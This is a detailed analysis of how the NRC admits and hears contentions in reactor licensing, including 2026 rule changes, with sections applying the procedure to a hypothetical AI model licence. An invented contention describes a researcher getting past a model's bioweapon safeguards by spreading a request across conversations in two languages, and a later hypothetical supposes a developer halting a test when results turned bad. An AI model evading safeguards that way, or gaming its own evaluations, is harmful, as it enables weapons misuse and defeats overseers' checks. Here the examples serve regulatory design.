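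The Commission adopted the task force's stricter test in August 1989 and gave boards the dismissal power Cotter wanted. It rejected his timetable because, except on environmental issues, it wanted hearings to examine the application, not the quality of the staff's work. Petitioners could still file new contentions if a staff document differed significantly from the application. Some of the more than 150 commenters predicted that getting a contention admitted would become "virtually impossible." In 2004 the Commission extended the test to its informal hearings and said that petitioners had generally been able to meet it.

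The NRC's history makes a good case that the old standard was too loose, but the agency wrote that history partly to defend the new standard. The figures from Shearon Harris are also ambiguous. About 50 admitted contentions never reached a hearing, but they may have been worthless, or the applicant may have dealt with them during the negotiations.

### What the courts have allowed

The courts have mostly let the NRC decide how much to require of intervenors. A citizens' group opposing two reactors at Midland, Michigan, argued that the agency should consider energy conservation as an alternative to the plant, but gave little detail. The agency declined to pursue the idea without a stronger initial showing, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). The Court wrote that intervenors had to make their participation meaningful and that a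 licensing case should not be "a game or a forum to engage in unjustified obstructionism".

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down an NRC rule that kept the results of emergency drills out of licensing hearings. The NRC considered those results when it decided whether to license a plant, and the court held that the agency could not exclude an issue material to its own decision from a hearing required by the Atomic Energy Act.

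The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, then used that ruling to challenge the 1989 test and lost. In 1990 the same court held that the test only required petitioners to raise subjects early and support them, and did not remove any subject from the hearing. The court left open a future challenge if the NRC applied its rules to shut out a material issue that nobody could have raised sooner.

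In a later case, the NRC's own judges disagreed about how to apply the test. A board admitted a contention from Beyond Nuclear and other groups that offshore wind could replace the power from the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which was seeking a renewed licence. The Commission reversed the board in 2012 because the contention lacked support. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the Commission and called the groups' case a "backdoor challenge" to the 1989 rule.

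### The refinements of 2026

The final rule of November 2026 keeps the six requirements and makes two of them more exact. Petitioners must now identify the legal requirement on which each contention rests and state whether it alleges an omission or an inadequacy, according to the National Law Review. The NRC proposed both changes in March, arguing that naming the legal requirement would prevent confusion, for instance about whether a contention concerned safety or the environment. It also argued that when a petitioner did not make clear whether it was alleging an omission or an inadequacy, the applicant, staff and board had to spend time preparing for both.

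Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, said that the standard for admitting contentions has not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). That is nearly right, because petitioners already needed a legal requirement in mind to show that a point was material, and a lawyer would usually have named it. Having to name it will matter more to people without lawyers, who may know what is wrong with an application but not which regulation it breaks.

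The NRC dropped a more ambitious proposal. Applicants would have had to answer contentions with evidence on the merits, and petitioners could have replied with more evidence, before the board decided whether to admit any contentions. The board would still have had to ignore the merits in that decision. Petitioners would have paid for much of a hearing before knowing whether they would get one.

The March proposal also set a higher bar for contentions filed late in a case, and the final rule keeps a version of it. After a date that depends on the type of application, a petitioner must meet the standard for reopening a closed record. The March proposal described that standard as requiring a contention to be timely, concern a significant issue, and be likely to materially affect the outcome. Much of the information that Cotter thought petitioners should see before filing can arrive late in the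 review, so contentions that rely on it may face the higher bar.

### How many get through

Boards reject most of the contentions they receive, but a case can go ahead if they admit one. The Commission could therefore say that petitioners were generally able to meet the test even though most of their objections failed.

Opponents have challenged nearly every application for an early site permit or combined licence for a large reactor. The NRC granted combined licences for large reactors at eight sites between 2012 and 2018, and opponents requested a hearing on all eight. Boards admitted at least one contention in six cases, but only four reached an evidentiary hearing: Fermi 3, Levy County and Turkey Point in Florida, and South Texas. At Vogtle and North Anna, the admitted contentions were resolved before that stage.

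These numbers show that the test is strict but that some contentions pass it. They cannot show whether boards rejected the right contentions. Boards take no evidence on contentions they reject, so the record usually does not show whether the petitioner was right. The admission rate would be low if most objections were poor, but also if the test were too hard for volunteers to meet in the time they had.

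### Trivial disputes and real ones

Lawyers for applicants think too many disputes still get through. Orrick argues that the process has at times led to long litigation over issues with "limited material impact" on safety or the environment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, supports keeping the public's chance to raise concerns. But for late contentions, it wants the Commission to tell boards to apply the tests for standing and admission strictly, and to exclude matters that would not significantly improve the review. A trivial dispute takes up the time of engineers who should be reviewing the reactor, and the delay costs the applicant money even when its design is sound.

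Opponents worry that they will lose their case before anyone has looked at the evidence. Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group in Pennsylvania, made this complaint in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*. It says the mandatory hearing now takes place before the staff's review exists and produces no findings. Anyone who wants an independent check on that review must ask for a contested hearing, and the NRC can dismiss the request on procedural grounds. If the group is right about the mandatory hearing, the test for contentions matters more than it used to, because if a reactor's opponents fail it, there is no hearing on the finished review.

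The critics' best evidence may be a dispute from the 1980s over the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Local opponents wanted the NRC to consider how an earthquake could complicate the emergency response to a reactor accident. The Commission kept the issue out of the hearing because it thought an earthquake and a release of radiation were too unlikely to coincide, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in 1986. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident and also damaged the roads and equipment that the emergency response needed. Fukushima shows that a risk can be real even when it seems too remote to deserve a hearing, though it does not prove that Diablo Canyon's emergency plans were inadequate or that a hearing would have improved them.

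The NRC responds that people can still raise a concern in comments, at public meetings or in a petition to change the rules, though a board has to rule on a concern only if it has been admitted as a contention.

### A standard to plead against

The requirement to show that a point is material makes sense only if the law has set out what an applicant must prove. For reactors it mostly has, because although the statutory standard of "adequate protection" is vague, the NRC has spent decades turning it into detailed rules, such as the limit on cladding temperature. A petitioner who can show that an applicant's calculated temperature exceeds that limit has a contention.

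AI law gives intervenors much less to cite. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but each developer chooses its own thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Neither law creates a licence of the kind that a reactor needs. If a legislature added a licence to rules like these and copied the NRC's test, an intervenor could often show that a model was dangerous but not that its developer had broken a rule.

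The history of reactor licensing suggests that detailed safety standards should come before a strict test for contentions. When the unions contested Fermi 1 in 1956, the AEC had few such standards. It adopted general design criteria for reactors in 1971, and the NRC imposed its stricter test in 1989, when petitioners had a large body of rules to cite. If an AI regulator began with the 1989 test, its first intervenors would have to cite standards that it had not yet written.

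### Testing an AI contention

Suppose that a developer needs a licence to release a model, and that a regulation requires it to show that its safeguards would stop a skilled and persistent user from getting help to make a biological weapon. A group of researchers files this contention, which is invented:

> This is a contention of adequacy. The application does not show that the model's safeguards meet the regulation on biological weapons. Section 5 reports 40 hours of testing, all in English. In the attached declaration, Dr A explains how she got past the same safeguards on the developer's current model in six hours by spreading one request over several conversations in two languages.

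The contention is specific and explains its basis. It is within scope because the licence covers release. It might be out of scope if the licence covered only training, or if the regulator had already approved the safeguards in an earlier case and treated that approval as final. The contention is material because the regulator must find that the safeguards meet the regulation before it can issue the licence.

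The requirement for support is harder to meet. Dr A's evidence concerns the current model, and the developer would reply that it has since improved the safeguards. She probably could not have tested the new model, since it is not yet public. A board that followed the NRC's approach should still accept her declaration if she explained her method and why she expected it to work again. If she merely asserted that the safeguards were weak, the contention would fail, however well qualified she was.

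The developer would also argue that there is no genuine dispute, because researchers can always suggest more tests. That argument defeats a contention that asks only for 80 hours of testing instead of 40, but it should not defeat this one, which identifies a way around the safeguards that the developer's tests did not cover. The board should decide at the hearing whether the new version blocks that method, so it should admit the contention.

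Under a law that only requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, the same contention would probably fail. If the published framework promised 40 hours of testing, the developer did what it promised, and Dr A's discovery would have no bearing on any finding the regulator had to make. The researchers would have a stronger case if the framework had promised testing in several languages, but a developer that expected such challenges could promise less next time.

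A regulator could avoid this by letting intervenors challenge the developer's safety case. If the safety case claimed that the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, a petitioner could dispute that claim with evidence, even if no regulation set a numerical limit. The regulator would have to specify which claims every safety case must make, or developers would leave out the ones that were hardest to defend. Boards would also have few earlier decisions to guide them on how much evidence was enough, so the first cases would be slow and their results hard to predict.

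The NRC's bar on attacking regulations would need more care in AI licensing. Reactor technology changes slowly enough that petitioning to amend a rule is a reasonable alternative, though petitioners often wait years for an answer. A testing standard for AI models could be out of date before the regulator answered such a petition. One compromise would let intervenors challenge a standard with evidence that did not exist when the regulator adopted it. Developers would object that they could then comply with every rule and still lose. The regulator would also need to decide whether a successful challenge should block the licence or only start a review of the standard.

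## How a contested hearing runs and how it is appealed

Most of a contested hearing happens on paper. The parties file written evidence, and a board of three judges questions the witnesses and issues a written decision. The losing side can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal appeals court. The procedure took its present form in 2004, when the NRC replaced trial-like hearings with simpler ones. Its final rule of November 2026 keeps the order of the steps but starts the evidentiary hearing earlier and sets firmer deadlines.

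### From the notice to a ruling

The NRC first publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, inviting requests for a hearing on an application. In the most complex cases, petitioners have 60 days to respond. A petition must establish standing and set out every contention the petitioner can support at that point.

The applicant and the staff then file answers, in which they mostly argue about whether the contentions meet the rules for admission. The petitioner can reply but cannot add new grounds. Under the rules that the November 2026 rule replaces, answers are due in 25 days and the reply seven days later. The board often hears the parties argue in person or by telephone before it rules on each contention in writing.

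If the board rejects a petition entirely, the petitioner can appeal to the Commission immediately. An applicant can also appeal immediately if it thinks the board should have refused the hearing. A petitioner who gets one contention admitted and four rejected generally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal the rejections.

Under the rules in force in July 2026, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), the NRC's staff must become a party to an informal hearing only if they denied the application or the board decides that their participation would materially help. Otherwise, they have 15 days after the board admits a contention to say whether they will join. In reactor cases they usually do, and they often defend the application alongside the company because their own review has found it acceptable.

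### Written testimony and the judges' questions

Once the board admits a contention, the parties exchange documents. A party that thinks no real dispute of fact remains can ask for summary disposition, in which the board decides the contention without a hearing.

For the contentions that survive, each party files a statement of its position and written testimony from its experts, then a rebuttal to the other side's filings. The parties can also propose questions for the board to ask. The board keeps these confidential until it asks them or decides the case, so that witnesses cannot rehearse their answers.

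The judges do most of the questioning at the hearing. A party must ask permission to cross-examine a witness, and the board grants it only if it finds cross-examination necessary for an adequate record. Afterwards, the parties usually submit the findings they want the board to make. The board then issues an "initial decision", which rules on each contention and gives reasons. This becomes the NRC's final decision on the contentions unless the Commission reviews it.

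### The burden of proof

The applicant must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the board must find the applicant's position more likely than not to be correct. In a dispute over the 2,200°F limit on fuel cladding temperature, for example, the applicant loses if its expert calculates a peak of 2,100°F, the intervenor's expert calculates 2,300°F, and the judges find both equally convincing.

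An intervenor must still produce enough evidence to put a contested point in doubt before the applicant has to overcome that evidence. On environmental contentions, the staff must defend their own environmental impact statement, because the National Environmental Policy Act places that duty on the agency.

The standard the applicant must meet is also less exact than the cladding example suggests. The general safety standard is "reasonable assurance". Opponents of a renewed licence for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey argued that the owner must show with 95% confidence that corrosion had not made the steel containment shell too thin. In 2009 the Commission held that reasonable assurance did not equal 95% or any other percentage, but depended on technical judgement and compliance with the NRC's rules. A federal appeals court upheld the renewal in 2011. A board therefore asks whether it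 is more likely than not that the applicant has given reasonable assurance, and the answer can depend heavily on which expert the judges trust.

### The end of trial-like hearings

Before 2004, contested reactor cases ran much like civil trials. Lawyers could question the other side's witnesses under oath before the hearing, demand written answers to written questions, and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing.

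The NRC had been trying to shorten these cases for years. In 1998 it issued a policy statement advising boards how to manage them and finish on time. It also re-examined what kind of hearing the Atomic Energy Act required. The resulting rule, *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), moved most reactor cases to the informal procedure described above, which lawyers call Subpart L after its place in the NRC's regulations. It kept the trial-like procedure, Subpart G, for uranium enrichment plants and a few other kinds of case. A reactor contention could also qualify for Subpart G if it depended on an eyewitness's credibility about a past event, or on someone's motive or intent.

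Citizens' groups led by the Citizens Awareness Network, an anti-nuclear organisation in New England, challenged the rule in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act entitled them to a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, and that the new procedure did not provide one.

In *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), the court upheld the rule without deciding whether the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal hearing, because the new procedure would satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act even if one was required. That law gives a party only the cross-examination needed for "a full and true disclosure of the facts". The NRC told the court that its own test, whether cross-examination was necessary for an adequate record, was equivalent. The court also accepted the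 loss of depositions and written questions, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act does not guarantee the parties any exchange of evidence before a hearing. It warned that the rule could be challenged again if the NRC applied it less generously than it had promised.

The ruling left intervenors with a weaker way to question witnesses. A lawyer who cross-examines an engineer can follow an evasive answer with another question, but a party that submits questions in advance must rely on the judges to notice the evasion. Groups without an expert lost the most, since cross-examination had been one of the few ways they could expose a weakness. But two of the three judges on a typical board have technical training and may question an engineer about a computer model better than most lawyers could. Reactor disputes are also more often about assumptions and calculations than about whether a witness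 is lying.

The First Circuit's decision may also have made a 2026 rule change easier. Congress requires a hearing on the record for uranium enrichment plants, so the NRC had kept those cases in Subpart G. The final rule moves them to Subpart L, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. The court's reasoning supports the move, because the court found that Subpart L could meet the requirements for a formal hearing.

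### The Vogtle licence

The case over Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle, in Georgia, shows how a group can be granted a hearing but never reach the stage where evidence is heard. Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, applied in March 2008 for a combined licence to build and operate two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors. The NRC published its notice that September. On 17 November, five groups filed a joint petition: Atlanta Women's Action for New Directions, the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, the Center for a Sustainable Coast, Savannah Riverkeeper and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy.

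The same five groups were already contesting the early site permit for the two units, a separate case in which they disputed the plant's effects on the Savannah River. The board heard evidence in that case in March 2009 and ruled for the company in June. In the combined licence case, the groups proposed three contentions. In one, they argued that the application was incomplete because it relied on revisions to the AP1000 that the NRC had not yet certified. Another concerned low-level radioactive waste, such as used filters and resins. The disposal site at Barnwell, South Carolina, had stopped taking waste from most states, including Georgia, in July 2008, and the groups objected that the application did not explain where the waste would go if no other site opened.

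In March 2009 the board admitted the contention about waste and rejected the other two. It was a contention of omission, so Southern Nuclear could answer it by supplying what was missing. The company added a plan to store the waste at the plant for longer, and in May 2010 the board ended the contention without an evidentiary hearing.

In August 2010, some of the groups filed a new contention based on a report by Arnold Gundersen, a nuclear engineer, who argued that corrosion could open holes in the AP1000's steel containment and let radioactive gas escape. The board refused to admit that contention in November, and the Commission upheld the refusal in September 2011. By then the Fukushima accident had happened, and the groups argued that the environmental review should take account of what an NRC task force had learned from it. The board rejected that contention too.

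The Commission held the mandatory hearing in September 2011 and authorised the licence by four votes to one on 9 February 2012. Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the reactors would incorporate the safety changes prompted by Fukushima before they started operating. The groups and several allies challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against them in May 2013. It found that they had not identified a specific environmental effect at Vogtle that the NRC's review had missed.

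In more than three years, the groups obtained a plan for storing waste but no hearing on the combined licence. The board never took evidence on their concerns about corrosion or Fukushima, so it would be unfair to say the board found them wrong.

### Appeal to the Commission

A party that loses before a board can petition the Commission to review the decision. A separate appeal panel heard these appeals from 1969 to 1991, but the NRC abolished it and the commissioners now hear them themselves. They can decline a case, and in deciding whether to take it they consider whether the board made a clear error of fact, departed from precedent, made a harmful procedural mistake, or decided an important question of law or policy. The Commission seldom overturns findings of fact because the board's judges heard the witnesses.

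The November 2026 rule shortens the deadline for a petition from 25 days to 20, according to Gayed. A board's decision normally takes effect at once, so the NRC can issue the licence while an appeal is pending. The losing party can ask for a stay, which postpones the effect of the decision, but it must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The Commission refused a stay at Vogtle in April 2012, two months after it authorised the licence.

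This appeal is less independent than one to a court, because the commissioners also supervise the staff and vote on the licence. But they know the technical field and can correct a board quickly, whereas a court case can take a year or more.

### Review in court

A party has 60 days from the NRC's final order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Since *NRC v. Texas*, "party" has meant the applicant or an admitted intervenor.

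The court reviews the NRC's record rather than holding a new hearing. It asks whether the evidence supports the NRC's findings and whether the agency explained its decision and followed the law. On technical questions, it defers heavily to the agency. The Supreme Court held in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983) that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Courts no longer defer in the same way on the meaning of statutes, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Intervenors therefore have a better chance arguing that the NRC misread the law than that its engineers made a mistake.

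That pattern held even before 2024. In 2006 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group opposed to spent-fuel storage at Diablo Canyon. The NRC had refused on principle to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site, and the court found the agency's reasons inadequate. The ruling obliged the NRC to study the question, and it concluded that the effects would not be significant. The court upheld that conclusion in 2011, so the group's earlier win did not stop the project.

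### The 2026 timetable

Boards already had schedules before 2026. The NRC (2005) adopted "model milestones" and told boards to use them as a starting point. They were not binding, and the NRC acknowledged in its March 2026 proposal that boards sometimes exceeded them substantially. They were also generous. For trial-like hearings, the milestones reproduced by FindLaw allowed the parties up to 275 days after the board granted a hearing just to file their written testimony.

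The final rule, at 91 Fed. Reg. 69,446, sorts cases into three tracks, which the National Law Review describes:

- **Standard** proceedings are the most complex. They include applications for reactors whose design the NRC has not already approved.
- **Focused** proceedings include licence renewals, most amendments, early site permits and combined licences that use a certified design. Another pair of AP1000s would normally belong here.
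- **Expedited** proceedings are the simplest, such as a small increase in a plant's power that relies on more accurate measurement.

The tracks do not cover enforcement cases, licence transfers, denied applications, the high-level waste repository or the late hearing on whether a plant with a combined licence meets its acceptance criteria.

The NRC's notice for each case must now give a Standard Hearing Completion Date. Gayed puts it at 262 days after the notice on the standard track, 217 on the focused track and 147 to 162 on the expedited track. The steps of a standard case add up as follows.

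| Step | Days allowed | Day of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioners file standing and contentions | 60 | 60 |
| Applicant and staff answer, petitioners reply | 32 | 92 |
| Board rules on the petition | 35 | 127 |
| Parties file evidence, board holds hearing and issues initial decision | 135 | 262 |
| Losing party petitions the Commission | 20 | 282 |

The 32 days for answers and replies are an inference from the other figures. They match the older rules, which allowed 25 days for answers and seven for replies. They also account for the time left in the focused track after 45 days for the petition, 30 for the ruling and 110 for the evidence and decision. The board can miss its deadlines for ruling on petitions and contentions only in extraordinary circumstances.

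Reports of the rule disagree about how long a case may last. The National Law Review reports that the NRC expects standard and focused proceedings to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months. The Vanguard USA, citing the American Nuclear Society's news service, gave 18 months for a standard hearing and 12 for a focused one, but those figures are better understood as schedules for the whole application. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, tells the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on continued operation of an existing one within a year. The National Law Review also describes standard cases as those usually on an 18-month schedule.

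Even 11 months is longer than the 262 days (less than nine months) in the table, probably because the table's figure is for a case that goes straight through and the 11 months is for one that does not. In its March proposal, the NRC planned for two successive hearings within the 18-month or one-year limit, the second on contentions that arise later in the review. The completion date would then mark the end of the first round, and some cases could continue after it.

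Few cases will go through all the steps. Gayed reports that the NRC expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year, with boards granting the requests in about 60% of them and about a third reaching an evidentiary hearing.

### Hearings before the review is finished

Until now, evidentiary hearings have generally started only after the staff completed their review. Under the new rule, a hearing must start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. Gayed lists two exceptions: the staff may need more time to settle their view of the contention, or a party may intend to ask the board to dismiss it or decide it without a hearing. According to The Vanguard USA, Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, told reporters that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent" because it would finish no later than the staff's technical review.

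An early hearing has an advantage for both intervenors and applicants. If an intervenor proves a fault while the staff are still reviewing the design, the applicant can correct it before committing as much money to the project. But the intervenor must also present its case without the staff's finished safety evaluation, which might contain the strongest evidence for that case. Judge Cotter raised this problem in the 1980s about filing contentions, and it now applies to presenting evidence as well. How serious it becomes depends largely on how readily boards accept that the staff are not ready to take a position.

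If the staff's work later reveals something new, the intervenor can file another contention. After the completion date, however, a contention that raises a new issue must meet the standard for reopening a closed record, and some hearing schedules also become faster. The NRC explained in March that it wanted only critical issues to enter a case so late. It also proposed that a new contention should not count as pending until the board found good cause for its late filing, so that nobody could hold up a licence simply by submitting one.

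At Vogtle, a September 2008 notice and a 217-day focused track would have put the completion date in April 2009. The groups raised the corrosion problem 16 months after that date and the Fukushima findings more than two years after it. Both contentions would have faced the higher reopening standard, although nobody could have written the second before the accident. That standard allows for significant new information, so a disaster at another plant might meet it, but a less dramatic problem that emerges from the staff's review might not.

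### The same procedure for an AI model

Written testimony and questions from technical judges would suit many disputes about AI models, such as whether a test measured what the developer claimed. They would work less well for disputes about conduct. If a former employee alleged that a company had stopped a test when the results turned bad, the board would have to decide whom to believe and what the company had intended. The 2004 rule reserves trial-like procedure for that kind of question, and an AI regulator would probably need it more often than the NRC does.

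The burden of proof would also decide more cases in AI licensing than in reactor licensing. Engineers can calculate the temperature of fuel cladding, but nobody can calculate as reliably the chance that a new model will help someone carry out an attack. When the evidence on both sides is weak, a board would tend to refuse the licence if the burden were on the developer and grant it if the burden were on the intervenor. A legislature should choose openly in the statute who bears the burden instead of inheriting the rule from reactor law.

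If the developer kept training the model during the staff review, a board that held its hearing then might find that the safeguards worked on a version the company no longer planned to release. The board could require the developer to freeze the model before the hearing, or to show that later changes did not affect the findings.

Letting a licensing decision take effect during an appeal would be riskier for AI than for reactors. A utility that wins a combined licence still has years of construction ahead, so the Commission or a court has time to correct a mistake before the reactor runs. An AI company could release its model the same day. If it offered the model only through its own service, it could withdraw it after losing an appeal, but if it published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people could keep copies that no court order would recover. For that kind of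 release, the regulator could automatically delay the licence until the first appeal was over, though developers of safe models would have to wait some weeks.

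## What intervenors and the public may see

To get a contention admitted, a petitioner must identify what is wrong with an application, which usually means reading it. Most of a reactor application is open to anyone. The NRC posts applications, its correspondence with applicants and its own reviews in an online database called ADAMS, and its regulations treat these records as public except to protect company secrets, sensitive details about plants, security arrangements and classified information. Petitioners have to do more, and usually wait longer, to see more dangerous information.

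### Company secrets

A reactor vendor may not want competitors to see the composition of a new fuel or the computer code it uses to predict temperatures in an accident. To keep such details out of ADAMS, the company must ask the NRC to withhold them under 10 CFR 2.390 and give its reasons in a sworn statement. The NRC considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether anyone could get it elsewhere, and whether publishing it would probably harm the company's competitive position. The company normally also supplies a public version with the confidential passages removed. Section 2.390 remains, but in November 2025 the NRC rescinded one of its provisions, along with other procedural rules that it considered redundant or inconsistent with statutes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), a law firm's commentary.

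An intervenor can usually see the full version if it bears on an admitted contention. The company may agree to this if the intervenor signs a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise, the board can issue a protective order, which names the lawyers and experts who may read the documents and requires them to use the documents only for the case and to return or destroy their copies afterwards. When witnesses discuss the secrets, the judges close that part of the hearing, and they remove the secrets from the published decision. An intervenor's best expert may also work for the vendor's competitors, which gives the vendor a reason to object.

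### Sensitive unclassified information

Some details would help an attacker but don't belong in the stricter categories below. These can include drawings of equipment locations or a study of how high water would rise at a plant if an upstream dam failed. The NRC labels both these details and company secrets "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information".

A petitioner may need this material to write a contention, so the NRC's Secretary issues orders with some hearing notices that let people request access early. Under the standard order, which predates the 2026 rule, a petitioner has 10 days from the notice to ask. It must describe how the licence could harm it, explain why it needs the information to take part, and show that the public version is not enough. The staff then have 10 days to decide whether the petitioner is likely to establish standing and has a legitimate need. If they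 agree, they have another 20 days to prepare the documents and a draft protective order. The petitioner signs a promise not to disclose the material and has 25 days after receiving it to file contentions based on it. If the staff refuse, the petitioner has five days to take the dispute to a judge.

The first of these deadlines is the hardest to meet. A local group would have 10 days to notice the announcement, find out which documents have gaps, and work out why the gaps matter, perhaps before it has hired an expert.

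### Safeguards information

"Safeguards information" is a legal category for details of how a plant protects itself, such as the number of guards, their response times and the weak points in its defences. Congress created the category in 1980, and disclosing this information without permission can be a crime.

To see safeguards information, a person must be trustworthy and need to know it. The NRC checks trustworthiness through a background investigation that includes fingerprints and a criminal record check, although it exempts some officials, such as state governors and their representatives, from fingerprinting. In a hearing, a person meets the need-to-know test if they need the information to argue a specific contention and have the skill to use it, so a lawyer may have to bring in a security specialist. The specialist must follow strict rules for reading and storing the documents, and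 the board hears testimony about them in closed session.

Getting access to safeguards information takes much longer. The standard order gives the staff up to 180 days from the request to finish the investigation and propose a protective order. A petitioner who asked on day 10 could wait until day 190 and would then have 25 days to write a contention. Even if the judges approved the order at once, that period would end on day 215. On the focused track, the hearing completion date is day 217. If the NRC keeps these allowances, a contention that depends on safeguards information could easily arrive after that date and have to meet the stricter standard for reopening the record.

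A board can extend a deadline for exceptional reasons. In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC gave the example of a board that allowed more time to request a hearing on the McGuire and Catawba plants because security information became unavailable after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody knows whether a board would treat the delay from an ordinary background check as exceptional, but it probably would not, because the NRC can foresee that delay.

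### Classified information

Seeing classified information requires a full security clearance as well as a need to know. Ordinary reactor applications contain little classified information, but it matters more for uranium enrichment plants, because the same technology can make material for nuclear weapons. Under its rules, the NRC can consider clearances for a reasonable number of an intervenor's lawyers and experts, but the investigations take months, and a refusal can leave the intervenor without its chosen expert.

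Under these rules, a party that offers classified evidence must also submit an unclassified statement of what the evidence contains, as accurate and complete as secrecy permits. This lets the public know at least what the evidence was about.

Classified information could become more common in reactor cases. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, opponents including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department argued that the data could carry classified restrictions and that the rule could therefore bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that its own review would be as independent as before. Its staff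 can obtain clearances to see the data, but an intervenor would still struggle to dispute test results it could not read.

### What the parties must show each other

Once a board admits a contention, each side must disclose relevant documents without being asked. Until the 2026 rule, NRC staff also had to compile a hearing file containing the application, the correspondence about it and the main documents from their review. Since the 2004 rule, parties in ordinary reactor cases have received little beyond these disclosures.

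The final rule of November 2026 ended the hearing file. It also lets the parties withhold nonpublic draft documents and certain internal communications, the National Law Review reports. Many parties already agreed to leave out drafts.

In its March proposal the NRC had argued that the hearing file took a lot of work and gave litigants little of value. The file covered the whole application rather than just the points in dispute, and the practice of compiling it began before the agency put applications online. Anyone who had trouble searching ADAMS could ask the agency's public document room staff for help.

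Lawyers for applicants partly disagreed. Pillsbury's *Comments on Proposed Rule, "Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings"* (2026) recommended that the staff keep a simpler hearing file, mostly a list of the relevant documents and their ADAMS identification numbers. The firm wanted to spare its clients from reproducing large files that the NRC already held, and said a list would also address intervenors' concerns about navigating the database. The NRC could have adopted this with little effort or loss. The list would have helped a volunteer, who may not know what the document she needs is called, more than a nuclear utility's lawyers, who use ADAMS all the time.

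The March proposal went further and would have ended nearly all the staff's other disclosures, except where the staff had denied an application. The National Law Review does not list this among the proposals the NRC abandoned, so it probably survived in some form. The agency argued that the staff's disclosures mostly duplicated the applicant's or concerned internal documents that the staff would not normally hand over. It also described the staff as neutral, with no stake in the application.

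That last argument is weaker than the others. The staff have no money at stake, but when they join a case to defend their own review, an intervenor faces two opponents, and the staff may have no duty to disclose the documents behind their position. The NRC also pointed out that people can request early access to sensitive information under the Secretary's orders. Those orders help petitioners write contentions, but they do not replace disclosure once the case is under way.

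The NRC also proposed cutting the time for initial disclosures from 30 days to 20. Pillsbury objected that this was too short because applicants, who have the most to disclose, already often asked for extensions. It suggested that if the NRC kept the shorter period, it could require each party to disclose only the documents it planned to use. That would save applicants time but deprive intervenors of the documents they most need. For example, if an applicant had run two analyses of an accident and one gave a much higher fuel temperature, the broader duty would require it to disclose both, but Pillsbury's version would let it disclose only the favourable one. The firm argued that the First Circuit's 2004 ruling on informal hearings would allow this, and that an applicant, having the burden of proof, has every incentive to put enough information on the record. But an applicant wants to show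 that it meets the standard, so it has no reason to volunteer evidence that it does not.

### Security secrecy at Diablo Canyon

The dispute over spent fuel at Diablo Canyon shows how secrecy can limit a hearing even when a court has ruled the subject relevant. In December 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric, the plant's owner, applied for a licence to store spent fuel there in steel and concrete casks. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and its allies asked the NRC to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the surroundings. The Commission refused in 2003. It argued that an attack was too remote from the licence, that nobody could calculate its likelihood, and that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require a worst-case study. It also argued that a public environmental review was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security issues.

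In its 2006 ruling, the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected all four reasons. On secrecy, it held that the NRC might have to withhold some findings from the public but could not use that as an excuse for not studying the question. It also noted that members of the public could contribute information even if the agency could not tell them everything.

The NRC's staff then studied the question and published a supplement to their environmental assessment in 2007. They concluded that a successful attack was very unlikely and that even a severe one would probably give the nearest resident a dose below 5 rem, the annual limit for a nuclear worker. They did not reveal which attacks they had considered or the assumptions behind their dose estimate. Gordon Thompson, an expert for the Mothers for Peace, argued that attackers could pierce a cask and set fire to the fuel inside, which would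 release far more radiation. The group could not tell whether the staff had examined such an attack and found it harmless, or had excluded it as implausible.

The Commission handled the case itself instead of sending it to a licensing board. In January 2008 it admitted parts of the group's complaints about missing sources and unexplained assumptions. It made the staff list their sources and justify withholding the ones they kept secret, but it refused to litigate alternative attack scenarios. It also refused a closed hearing in which the group's representatives could have examined the secret material. It ruled for the staff that October. The group went back to the San Francisco court, which held in February 2011 that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the National Environmental Policy Act required the NRC to hold such a closed hearing.

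The NRC had serious reasons for its position. A list of the attacks its staff took seriously would show an attacker which ones to try, and a list of those they dismissed might help even more. An opponent can always imagine another attack, so hearings on them could go on indefinitely. The environmental law is also meant to inform the public, which learns nothing from a closed hearing.

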